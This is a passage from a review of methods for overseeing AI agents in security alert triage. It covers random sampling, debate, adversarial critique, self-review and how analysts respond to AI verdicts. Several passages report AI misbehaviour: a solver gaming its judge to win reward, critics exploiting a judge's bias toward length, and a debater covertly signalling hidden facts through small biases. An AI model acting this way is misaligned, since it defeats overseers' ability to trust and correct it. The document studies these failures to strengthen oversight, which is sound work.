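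Ordinary questioning offers no such guarantee. Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one AI model questioned another about its answers, with no prescribed checks. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong initial answers without a change, compared with 67% of its correct ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the correct ones. Stronger models may be better questioners, but an answer that is unchanged after questioning is little more likely to be right unless the questions could have exposed its errors.

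### How much to check at once

Someone reviewing an agent's plan can examine each action separately or read several together. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) compared these approaches in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, using six AI judges that had to approve actions before an agent carried them out. The researchers paired sound plans with copies containing one wrong action and showed the judges one to eight actions at a time.

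All six judges were best at telling sound plans from faulty ones when they read only one or two actions. With longer plans, they caught more errors mainly because they rejected more plans overall, both sound and faulty, and several rejected every plan in one of the two test settings. A major reason was that when a judge reads eight planned actions together, the agent has not yet carried out the early ones, so the judge cannot use their results to assess the later ones. In a follow-up, one judge rejected far fewer sound plans when given these results.

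Han and colleagues did not test human reviewers, who may do best with a different number of actions, but the missing results would be a problem for them too. An agent that asks permission to delete a user's account because "the previous search shows it is unused" should first run the search and attach the result.

### The limit of spot checks

An overseer who cannot check every claim can check a random sample. If 5% of an agent's claims are false, 20 random checks will catch at least one false claim with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 59 checks, the probability rises to 95%. A modest sample can show that an agent is unreliable, although it will not find most of the false claims.

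Spot checks are much worse at protecting an individual decision. If a report contains 100 claims and the decisive one is false, 20 random checks have only a 20% chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance, the overseer would have to check 95 claims.

It is better to first check the claims that would change the verdict if they were false. The agent's decision to close the alert about the guessed web address depended on having found no related activity, so checking the time of the alert or the name of the server would have been wasted effort. A few random checks are still useful, because otherwise an agent could learn to be careful only with the claims that overseers usually examine. Zhang and colleagues prove that a reviewer can follow up suspicions and keep a guarantee, as long as a fixed share of the checks is random. The follow-up questions don't strengthen the guarantee, so a small random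 share makes the review very long. If only a fifth of the checks in the example with 100 requirements were random, the organizer would need 1,663 passes.

### True claims that leave out what matters

Even checking the decisive claim as the agent worded it would not have helped the overseer. Anyone who repeated the agent's search for the address would have got the same result, and might have become more confident in the closure. If the agent had instead made its claim about the sender's other requests, the claim would have been false, and one query would have shown that.

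An agent that chooses its own claims can leave out ones that would count against its verdict, either deliberately or because it didn't think of them. The overseer can prevent some of this by deciding in advance which claims each type of verdict requires. To close an alert about a web request, for example, an agent might have to report on the sender's other requests, other requests to the same server, and any logins that followed. The overseer could then easily see if one was missing.

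A security team can test such a list by imagining that the verdict is wrong and asking which claim would then be false. If an attacker could be guessing addresses while every claim on the list remained true, the list is too short. For example, an attacker who sent each guess from a different computer would pass a check on each sender's other requests. A check for an unusual number of failed requests to the server could still reveal the attack, but only if it were on the list.

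## Adversarial critique

Whoever writes a list of required claims may not think of the one that matters. A critic that examines each case separately could notice what is missing, for example by asking what else the sender of a suspicious request had done.

In *self-review*, an agent checks its own work, usually in the same conversation where it did the work. In *separate critique*, a second agent receives the conclusion and the evidence and looks for faults. It may run on the same model as the first agent, but it starts without the first agent's reasoning. In *debate*, two agents argue for opposing answers before a judge, who may be a person or another model. A critic can agree with a sound conclusion, while a debater usually has to defend whichever answer it is assigned.

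### Debate over a hidden text

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. The proposal assumes that it is easier to argue for a true answer than for a false one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate using evidence that the judge could not see.

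In one debate experiment, two debaters read a science-fiction story, typically about 7,000 tokens long, and argued over a hard question about it. One defended the right answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one, in three rounds of up to 150 words per argument. The judge could not read the story and saw only the arguments and any quotations, which software marked as verified if they matched the text. An overseer of an AI agent is in a similar position when they see the transcript of a debate about the raw record but cannot read the record itself.

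For comparison, some judges saw only the question and the two answers. Others questioned a *consultant*, a single model that argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

| What the judge had to go on | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% correct | 60% correct |
| A consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed much of the gap. Human judges' confidence was also a fairly good guide to their accuracy. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they answered 94% of these correctly. When they chose the wrong answer after a debate, the debater with the right answer had usually argued weakly, often with poorly chosen quotations.

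Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made the judge less accurate with consultants but more accurate with debaters. The drop with consultants is what one would expect if an agent is rewarded for how things look to someone who cannot see the record. Accuracy rose with debaters because the added persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than it helped the other side.

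The experiment was easier than overseeing a security agent in two ways. Both debaters had read the whole story, whereas no agent reads all of a company's logs. The quotations were also checkable evidence. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, the debater with the wrong answer could have made up a different story and the judge could not have known.

### Mixed results since 2024

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, used the same kind of hidden-text debate to compare two ways of improving debaters. They selected written debating strategies over 20 generations, either for winning or for helping the judge reach the right answer. The strategies selected for winning did at least as well on new questions, and their accuracy fell less from the training questions to the new ones. But by the end of one run, strategies based on deception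 had overtaken those based on rational argument.

Debate can also help people judge questions on which they already have opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with a consultant. Debate had a clear advantage over consultancy among people with mainstream views, but among skeptics the advantage was 4.7 percentage points and not statistically significant.

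Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge statements about little-known scientific and technical developments. Debate raised individual accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but there were only two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50%. Results for model judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. In *SLMJury* (2026), small models judged whether answers were correct, and no debate beat its best member working alone.

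*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for some of these differences. In the study, weaker models judged a stronger model's solutions to programming and logic problems, with nothing hidden from the judge. A critic that could agree or disagree helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judges did much less checking of their own after seeing a critique. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique provided most of the benefit with less computation.

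### Five agents and 1,247 alerts

In all these experiments, the judge receives a question for which somebody else already has the evidence. An agent that triages alerts has to find the evidence first. Tsegai and colleagues tested five single-agent approaches on the same 1,247 alerts from a four-day replay, 225 of them attack-related. Each approach used GPT-4.1 and the same search tools.

| Approach | Method | Attack alerts missed |
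|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 40.4% |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 51.6% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 54.2% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticizes and revises its own verdict | 51.1% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its verdict | 70.2% |

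The rates for ReAct and Self-Refine follow from other published counts. Extra computation did not help. Direct-Prompt used about 5,000 tokens per alert and missed the fewest attacks, while Chain-of-Verification used about 33,000 and missed the most. Most of the attacks were detectable, since at least one approach caught 199 of the 225.

The agents treated empty searches as evidence of safety. Self-Refine, for example, dismissed 96.2% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 37.6% when they found something. Across the five approaches, the agents dismissed 1,148 alerts after retrieving no records. Of these dismissals, 937 (81.6%) were correct and 211 were missed attacks. Closing every alert without searching would have been about as accurate, because 82.0% of the alerts were harmless.

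Self-review introduced more errors than it corrected. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but overturned 79 correct ones. Its false alarms rose from 8 to 65, and it caught six fewer attacks. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 verdicts but overturned 132 correct ones, and the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the agent changed its verdict without retrieving any new records.

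Other experiments also find self-review unreliable. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) showed models the same errors in their own output and as if they came from someone else. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct when the errors seemed to be someone else's. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) therefore proposes having the model review its work in a new conversation, where it looks like outside material. Models can also be too critical of themselves. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), self-review found more errors than any other method but rejected 35% of correct answers. Self-review made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from a different model family.

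The agents investigated no more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating it. The number of searches differed by at most 25%, and four of the five approaches found fewer records before a dismissal. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before dismissing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one. It would be safer to investigate more before a dismissal, because an analyst examines escalated alerts again but may never look at dismissed ones.

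### How AIDA works

AIDA, the triage system that missed only seven of the 225 attack alerts, is Tsegai and colleagues' remedy for these habits. It divides the work among four components:

1. The Strategist reads the alert and decides what to search for. It can request up to five searches per round.
2. The Executor, which is ordinary software without a language model, runs each search and writes the result into a shared ledger. It records whether the search found something, found nothing or failed to run. The ledger is append-only, so later steps can add entries but cannot change or delete earlier ones.
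3. The Strategist commits to a verdict, gives its confidence, and cites the ledger entries that support the verdict. If it has used up its searches, it must decide from what it has.
4. The Adversary receives the alert, the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It checks whether the ledger supports the verdict, and can point to evidence that contradicts it or name missing evidence that might change it. It may also agree. It cannot run searches.
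5. The Judge weighs the verdict and the challenge against the evidence. To escalate an alert, it needs concrete evidence of malicious activity. To close one, it needs evidence of a harmless explanation or a sufficiently complete investigation. If something important is missing, it can send the Strategist back with a specific question, up to a limit of three rounds.

One alert concerned a successful login to an email server. The Strategist found seven logins to the same account from one internal address in three minutes, took this for scripted access, and called it an attack with 95% confidence. The Adversary objected that none of the logins had failed or come from outside, and that an email program that keeps reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge correctly closed the alert as harmless.

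*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) provides some independent support for hiding the Strategist's reasoning from the Adversary. It compared critics that saw only the task and the agent's changes with critics that saw everything the agent had done. The critics that saw less improved the work more, although the difference nearly disappeared when both kinds had to inspect the result visually.

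AIDA missed 3.1% of attacks and escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five single-agent approaches. It made 4.8 searches on average before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. An investigation took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents.

### What the critique contributed

The critique and the Judge reduced the number of harmless alerts passed to analysts from 43 to 12, but the critique did not cause the drop in missed attacks. The Judge overturned the Strategist's verdict on 31 alerts, all of them harmless ones that the Strategist had wanted to escalate, so the Strategist had already recognized every attack that AIDA caught. Every investigation ended after one round, so the Judge never sent the Strategist back for more evidence.

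Tsegai and colleagues also removed parts of the system and tested what was left on 300 of the alerts, including 54 attacks.

| Components used (besides the Executor) | Attacks missed | False alarms | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

Without the Judge, the Adversary makes the final decision and escalates too much. The effects of removing other parts are small enough to be due to chance. This includes the effect of removing the Adversary, which appears to help but more than doubles the number of tokens used.

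The Strategist's instructions are one likely reason it did so much better alone than ReAct, which also chooses its searches one at a time. The Strategist is told that finding no related events does not make an alert harmless, and that a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm. The researchers had refined the instructions for all the roles on 170 other alerts from the same replay. Because the reduced versions kept this basic guidance, the experiment cannot separate the effects of good instructions from those of the system's design. A company could try the instructions first, since they cost far less than three agents.

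The sample was also unusually easy to sort. Two detection rules, one for failed web requests and one for repeated failures from the same source, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A program that escalated only the alerts from these two rules would have missed 2.2% of attacks and raised no false alarms, which is better than AIDA on both counts. The agents had no advance information about this pattern, and the five single-agent approaches did badly despite it. But the test does not show whether AIDA can distinguish a scan from a harmless series of failed requests, such as those from a broken link, because the sample contained no such series. AIDA caught only one of the five attack alerts that did not come from web scanning.

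A second replay included other kinds of attack, such as password cracking and data theft. Only 20 of its 337 alerts were attack-related. AIDA caught 19 of those 20 and raised two false alarms. This is encouraging, but with so few attack-related alerts, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 24%.

Results also depended heavily on the model. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, matched GPT-4.1 on the 300 alerts, while the similarly small Llama 3.1 8B missed more than 90% of the attacks. In investigations that went to further rounds, Llama corrected 18 wrong verdicts but changed 33 correct ones to wrong. Evidently, structuring the argument does not make up for a model's inability to judge the evidence.

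### Shared blind spots

A critic is useful only if it notices things the agent missed, and models trained on similar data may miss the same things. In AIDA, a single model plays the Strategist, the Adversary and the Judge.

Using models from different companies may help less than one would expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The researchers estimate how many independent judges a group is worth as

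n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For these three models, ρ was 0.56, so they were worth 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4 independent judges. A group of ten judges, made from five smaller open models with two styles of prompt each, had a correlation of 0.21 and was worth about 3.5.

The problem may get worse as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by adding weaker models to a group of three strong ones, because the two kinds shared few errors. But the weaker models also made more errors, and the mixed group's majority verdict was right slightly less often (91.5% of the time) than that of the strong models alone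 (93.3%).

These experiments measure agreement on a verdict, but a critic can find something new without being independent in every respect. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the faults that different reviewers found. Two reviews by the same model overlapped by 52%, and reviews by different models by 37% to 46%, so even a second review by the same model found many new faults, and a different model found somewhat more. Similarly, the five triage approaches all ran on GPT-4.1, and the best of them missed 91 attacks, but all five missed only 26 of the same attacks.

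A security team can measure on its own alerts how often the critic misses the same attacks as the agent. The team needs a set of past cases with known answers, including attacks the agent missed, and can then count how many of those attacks the critic catches. The critic's accuracy on all alerts is a poor measure of this overlap, since it could be high even if the critic missed every attack the agent missed.

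### One record for both sides

A critic that shares none of the agent's blind spots may still have only the agent's evidence to work with. The one miss in the second replay was the alert about guessed web addresses, which AIDA itself closed. The Adversary and the Judge had the same single record as the Strategist and agreed to close the alert.

AIDA's rules allowed the Adversary to object that nobody had searched for the sender, but it did not object, and it could not run the search itself. It saw only the evidence that its opponent had chosen. The debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiment were in a better position, because each had read the whole story and could quote a passage that the other had left out.

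The obvious remedy is to let the critic search the logs and require it to run at least one search the agent did not, such as a search by sender in this case. *CORTEX* (2025), another system for triaging alerts, has several agents gather evidence and check one another's claims. It produced fewer false positives than single agents, but this does not show how many missed attacks the arrangement would prevent.

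Separate searches take more time and computation, so a company might reserve them for closures that rest on little evidence. They also work only if the evidence is in the logs. If a sensor has failed or an intruder has deleted the relevant lines, the agent and the critic will work from the same false record.

### Persuasive arguments for the wrong side

A critic that tries to win can mislead the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed this at Google DeepMind while training a model to solve mathematical problems. A weaker model judged the solutions, and its verdicts determined the rewards. Without a critic, however, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy was 74.7%,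 compared with 72.6% without one.

In preliminary experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favored long texts. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this, but also left the critic less room to explain a complicated fault. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it.

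*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports how human judges performed when debates were manipulated to exploit particular biases. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, and experience with debates did not help. Khan and colleagues found the opposite in ordinary debates, where confident verdicts were reliable. Overseers therefore cannot rely on their own confidence if one of the agents may be trying to manipulate the outcome.

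Truth may also give a debater less of an advantage than the original proposal for debate assumed. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models argued for true or false positions in conversations with people. False positions were less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth, but true and false positions were equally persuasive to people who were unsure. An overseer who cannot read the record will often be unsure. The people in the study heard only one side, though, and an opponent could have pointed out the errors.

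The best reply to the objection is to give the judge something to check. The judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiment benefited from a critic when they treated its statements as claims to verify. A critic of a closed alert could be required to attach a query to every objection, and software could run the query before anyone reads the argument. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) goes further by having the models cooperate instead of compete. They reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can verify, which improved the judge's accuracy by 12.9% on average. In the email case, the models might have agreed on the seven logins and left the Judge to decide only whether an email program could have made them.

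### Honest debate with another purpose

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) argues that even if a debate always ends in the right verdict and both sides report accurately, the interaction as a whole may be unsafe. Several honest arguments can support the same verdict, and a debater can choose among them for a purpose of its own. In the paper's example, a debater shows that a bridge is unsafe, but picks evidence suggesting that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the right verdict but also comes away with a belief about the cause that nobody tested.

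In an abstract debate about a long computation, one debater reports the probability that the next bit is 1 at each step. The opponent can stop the debate and dispute a report, which the judge then checks by taking samples. Because samples vary, the judge has to tolerate small errors. The first debater can use this tolerance to signal whether some hidden fact is true, raising every report by a small amount Δ if it is and lowering every report by Δ if it isn't.

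The signal hardly affects the debater's chance of winning as long as Δ is less than 1/(16d), where d is larger when small errors have more effect on the final answer. Over T steps, however, the information that the transcript reveals about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it levels off. A series of reports can therefore reveal the fact even if each report is accurate enough to pass.

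The leak is slow in this model. Because d is at least 150 in the setup, Δ has to stay below about 0.0004, and Δ²T reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps. A debate in ordinary language leaves far more room for choice than a reported probability does, so a few well-chosen sentences might be enough, but the proof does not cover that case.

Holland and colleagues suggest letting the opponent also challenge the average error over the last W reports. Random errors tend to cancel out, while a steady shift does not, so this check can detect shifts about √W times smaller, or a tenth as large when W = 100. But the judge has more to check, and a debater can still send a fainter signal over more steps.

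A security team could run into the bridge problem after an ordinary break-in. The agent and its critic may correctly agree that an alert was a real attack, while the evidence they quote makes a particular employee look careless. If the company intends to act on that impression, it should treat the employee's conduct as a separate question and have someone argue in the employee's defense.

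## How people respond to an AI's verdict

Summaries, flags, claims and critiques are meant to help an overseer judge an agent's work. But the overseer usually sees the agent's verdict too, and may simply agree with it. When the verdict is correct, agreement reveals little about how carefully the overseer checked it, if at all. Researchers have to observe what people do when the verdict is wrong to find out whether they still judge for themselves.

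*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error caused by automation bias. People make an *error of commission* when they follow incorrect advice, for example by disconnecting a healthy server because an agent called it infected. They make an *error of omission* when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies of aviation and monitoring tasks found both kinds long before current AI systems existed.

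A person can also follow good advice and still lose track of what is happening. *Situation awareness* is the ability to monitor a situation, understand it and predict how it will develop. A control room operator who has it notices that the pressure in a tank is falling, understands that the gas supply has failed, and can estimate how long the pressure will take to reach the danger limit. Without it, an operator may manage well by following the AI's advice but struggle when the AI fails.

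### Microsoft's phishing trial

Many companies ask employees to report emails that look like phishing, meaning attempts to trick them into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. Most reported emails are harmless, and Microsoft has an AI agent that sorts these reports. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested this agent with 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft. Bono works for Microsoft, so the company was testing its own product.

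The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono had to plant errors by reversing some of its verdicts and replacing the explanations. For instance, a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 came with the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email.

Each analyst judged 25 emails. The agent gave correct verdicts on 23 of them (19 harmless and four malicious). It wrongly labelled one malicious email "not malicious" and one harmless email "malicious". The control group of 52 analysts saw the emails in random order and did not know about the agent. A second group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and could open its explanations. Bono told them that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. They saw the five emails with "malicious" verdicts first. A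 third group of 59 saw the emails in the same order as the second group, but without the verdicts.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict and judged wrongly | Control group analysts who judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 12% | 18% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 14% | 35% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 46% | 17% |

When the AI wrongly labeled malicious emails "not malicious", analysts who saw the verdicts missed 46% of those emails, compared with 17% in the control group. Part of the difference may be due to the order of the emails. For analysts who saw the verdicts, the mislabeled email always came among the last 20, nearly all of which were harmless, while in the control group it could come anywhere. Data from the third group could have separated the effect of the verdicts from that of the order, but Bono compares only the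 other two groups on the planted errors.

Wrong "malicious" verdicts had no significant effect on analysts' error rate. Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp these verdicts, and points out that those who saw the verdicts spent 53% more time on each malicious email than the control group. But each analyst judged only one email with a wrong "malicious" verdict, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a decrease of 13 percentage points to an increase of 25.

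The verdicts also prevented many mistakes. Analysts who saw them called 14% of the harmless emails that the AI had sorted correctly malicious, compared with 35% in the control group. That is about four fewer false alarms per analyst across 19 such emails, but each analyst also missed an average of 0.29 more phishing emails. Analysts avoided roughly 14 false alarms for each additional miss, which would be a poor trade for a company that considers a missed phishing email 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

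The analysts had some reason to accept the verdicts quickly, because their pay depended on speed as well as accuracy. Those who took part in good faith earned between $35 and $85. But they could have checked every verdict, because each email came with a screenshot, its full text, a list of its links and safe copies of any attachments. An overseer who reviews a closure based on millions of log lines has a much harder job, and would probably catch fewer errors. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report*, 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra effort.

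### Should anyone read the closed cases?

Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges harmless without showing them to analysts. Bono estimated how well this works by combining the analysts' judgments on the flagged emails in the trial with the agent's verdicts on the rest. With an agent that made no errors, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. With an agent whose precision and recall were both 80%, and with 20% of emails malicious, they found 3.1 times as many. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from not reading the emails the agent had closed, and the other 17% came from the verdicts and explanations.

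Bono concludes that people should not review "not malicious" verdicts, because they mostly agree with them and reviewing takes time. The opposing argument is that nobody would then catch the malicious emails the agent misses. The trial offers some support for this argument, since analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict still caught the malicious email 54% of the time.

If an agent flags four of the five malicious emails in a queue of 25, analysts who read only the flagged emails would confirm 88% of those four, or 70% of all the malicious emails. If they read the whole queue, they would find 81%, but they would have to read 25 emails instead of the five flagged and would raise two or three more false alarms.

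Bono compares the 70% with the control group's 79%. Adjusting for the analysts' experience reduced the difference to four percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Bono takes this as a sign that the productivity gains did not reduce protection, but the trial was too small to support that conclusion, and its results are also consistent with a loss of about 15 percentage points.

If employees report 1,000 emails a week and 11.8% are malicious, as in Bono's set, an agent that misses one in five of them closes about 24 malicious emails every week. A company that never checks closed emails cannot find out that its agent misses this many. Microsoft could say that its agent was about 80% accurate only because it had measured the agent on large random samples.

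### Reviewing a sample with the verdict hidden

A company could let the agent close most emails without human review, then mix a random sample of them with flagged emails and have analysts judge them all without seeing the agent's verdicts. The control group in Bono's trial worked roughly this way. It caught 83% of the planted misses but also called 35% of the harmless emails malicious.

In the example of 1,000 emails a week, the agent would close about 880. A sample of 50 of these would contain one or two malicious emails on average, with a 74% chance of at least one. Reviewers as accurate as the control group would probably spot a malicious email in the sample, but they would also flag about 17 harmless ones, so the flagged emails would need a more careful second review. More than 20 other malicious emails would stay closed. The sample is mainly for measuring the agent's miss rate, so that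 the company can fix or replace an agent that misses too much.

In *TensorBound* (2026), a study of software faults, an AI model helped to filter fault reports. Reviewers examined 600 randomly chosen records from the rejected pile without seeing the model's decisions, its reasons or each other's labels. They found four that the filter should have kept. Even such a low rate can matter if the pile is large. Among 40,000 rejected records, it would mean about 267 missed faults, about the same number as the 264 that reviewers confirmed among the records that passed the filter.

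Reviewers can also use a first sample to decide where to look next. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a language model labeled LinkedIn records for a statistical analysis, and people read 350 of them without seeing its labels. They found 62 records that the model had missed and only eight that it had wrongly flagged, so the next round of checks belonged among the unflagged records. A first sample is not always enough to decide this. In a simulation with random errors, 400 checks were too few to show whether the flagged or the unflagged records needed more attention, and it took 1,500 to find out.

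Reviewers could also choose cases by how confident the agent is. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) looks for rules that keep the overall error rate below a target with as few reviews as possible, even if the agent adapts to earlier reviews. It assumes that a review always reveals whether the agent was wrong, which reviews by the analysts in Bono's trial often failed to do. When attacks are rare, an agent could also meet an overall target by closing every alert, so a SOC would need a separate target for missed attacks.

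Random review might also change how an agent behaves if the results are used in its training. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) analyzes a system in which one AI model answers, a second flags doubtful answers, and a judge reviews the flagged ones along with a random share of the rest. The random choice happens only after the answer and the flag are fixed, so neither model can adapt its output to it. When the judge finds a missed error, both models can lose reward, so the second model can still be penalized for an answer it didn't flag. Reviewing only a small share requires a heavy penalty. If the judge reviews 5% of unflagged answers and is always right, a penalty deters an error only if it is more than 20 times what the model gains from the error.

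Security companies already review random samples. Expel's *How to measure SOC quality* describes checking about 20 of 500 alerts a day, and Tevet (2025), in *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC*, reports that analysts check 5% of all alerts handled by Intezer's AI. PwC says that about 10% of closed tickets are usually reviewed. InfoGuard's *AI Analyses in the SOC* describes a stricter system, in which the SOC sets the sample size from a table and adjusts how closely it checks based on measured quality. These are companies' accounts of their own services, and they show that sampling is practical, but not that it finds missed attacks. A small sample will seldom include a rare miss, and reviewers would still have to recognize it.

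There is better evidence that the timing of the verdict matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025), a review of 37 studies, reports that people rely more on an AI if they see its recommendation before forming their own view. Forming a view first can lead to more accurate decisions.

An AI's advice can sway even experts who have already made their own judgment. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice moved their estimate across a 25% threshold. They corrected an error in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgment in 38. Those 38 cases are about 7% of all assessments, but the AI's advice was right in many of the 560, so the rate when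 it was wrong must have been higher. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, although it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. When the agent's verdict is hidden at first, a security operations center could avoid these reversals by recording the analyst's judgment before revealing the verdict.

### An AI adviser in a control room

The operators of a chemical plant can't set a case aside for a second reviewer, because the process continues while they think. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, had 92 people manage faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and the average age was 25. The researchers divided them into four groups, each with more support than the one before:

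1. The first group had all the alarms and used procedures on paper.
2. The second had fewer alarms, thanks to alarm rationalization.
3. The third also had the procedures on a screen.
4. The fourth also had an AI system that detected faults early, warned of the consequences and listed the steps needed to recover.

Everyone faced three scenarios. In the first, the automatic pressure control of a methanol tank failed, and the operator had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply failed, and the operator had to switch to a slow-starting backup and reduce the pump's power while the backup started. In the third, a cooling fault put the reactor at risk of overheating and set off an alarm flood. Only a colleague on site could repair the fault, so the operator had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes.

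Amazu and colleagues analyzed the data of 87 participants and estimated each group's chance of success with two statistical models.

| Estimated chance of success | All alarms | Fewer alarms | Procedures on screen | AI support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control fails | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Nitrogen supply fails | 69% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
| Reactor overheats, with alarm flood | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
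| The same flood, second model | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

The AI system clearly helped with the two easier faults. Operators with the system reacted and recovered faster than the third group and set off fewer alarms. In the flood, the only significant difference was that they acknowledged more alarms. In the first model, they rank behind both other groups that had fewer alarms, but in the second they rank ahead of every other group. With only about 20 people per group, the experiment can't show which model is right. A direct comparison gives firmer support to alarm rationalization, since the second group failed significantly less often in the flood than the first.

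*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same simulator, looked more closely at what the operators understood. It compared 25 people who had the AI system with 23 who did not. Most were again students, and some probably took part in both comparisons. In the first scenario, operators with the AI system took manual control after an average of 107 seconds, compared with 276 seconds for those without it. In the second, the averages were 63 and 267 seconds. In the flood they were 117 and 190 seconds, but this difference was not significant.

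Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured situation awareness by interrupting the operators with questions about the current state of the plant and what would happen next, and by having them rate their own awareness after each scenario. The group with the AI system did significantly worse on the questions, but the groups' self-ratings did not differ significantly. Operators with the AI system apparently understood less about the plant without realizing it.

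The paper also concludes that the AI system reduced workload, but the evidence for this is weak. The overall workload score did not differ significantly between the groups. Operators with the AI system were less frustrated, and their heart rates were somewhat lower, though the heart rate difference was only borderline significant.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues suspect that operators relied too much on the AI system. Working through a full procedure takes longer, but it teaches the operator more about the situation. They therefore recommend the AI system when time is short and the ordinary procedures otherwise. Their results don't fit this advice well, because the AI system helped least in the flood, which was the most pressing scenario.

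In the larger experiment, operators who rated their awareness low and their workload high were more likely to have failed. But they gave these ratings after each scenario, when having just seen a reactor overheat could have made them rate themselves worse. The ratings also failed to show the loss of awareness that the questions revealed. A plant manager would learn more by asking an operator which way the pressure is moving and why than by asking how well they are coping.

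### Do explanations help?

An explanation could make people think about a verdict before accepting it, but it could also make a wrong verdict more convincing, as the planted explanations in Bono's trial may have done. *Trusting the Tool* summarizes earlier research in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance, but reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone.

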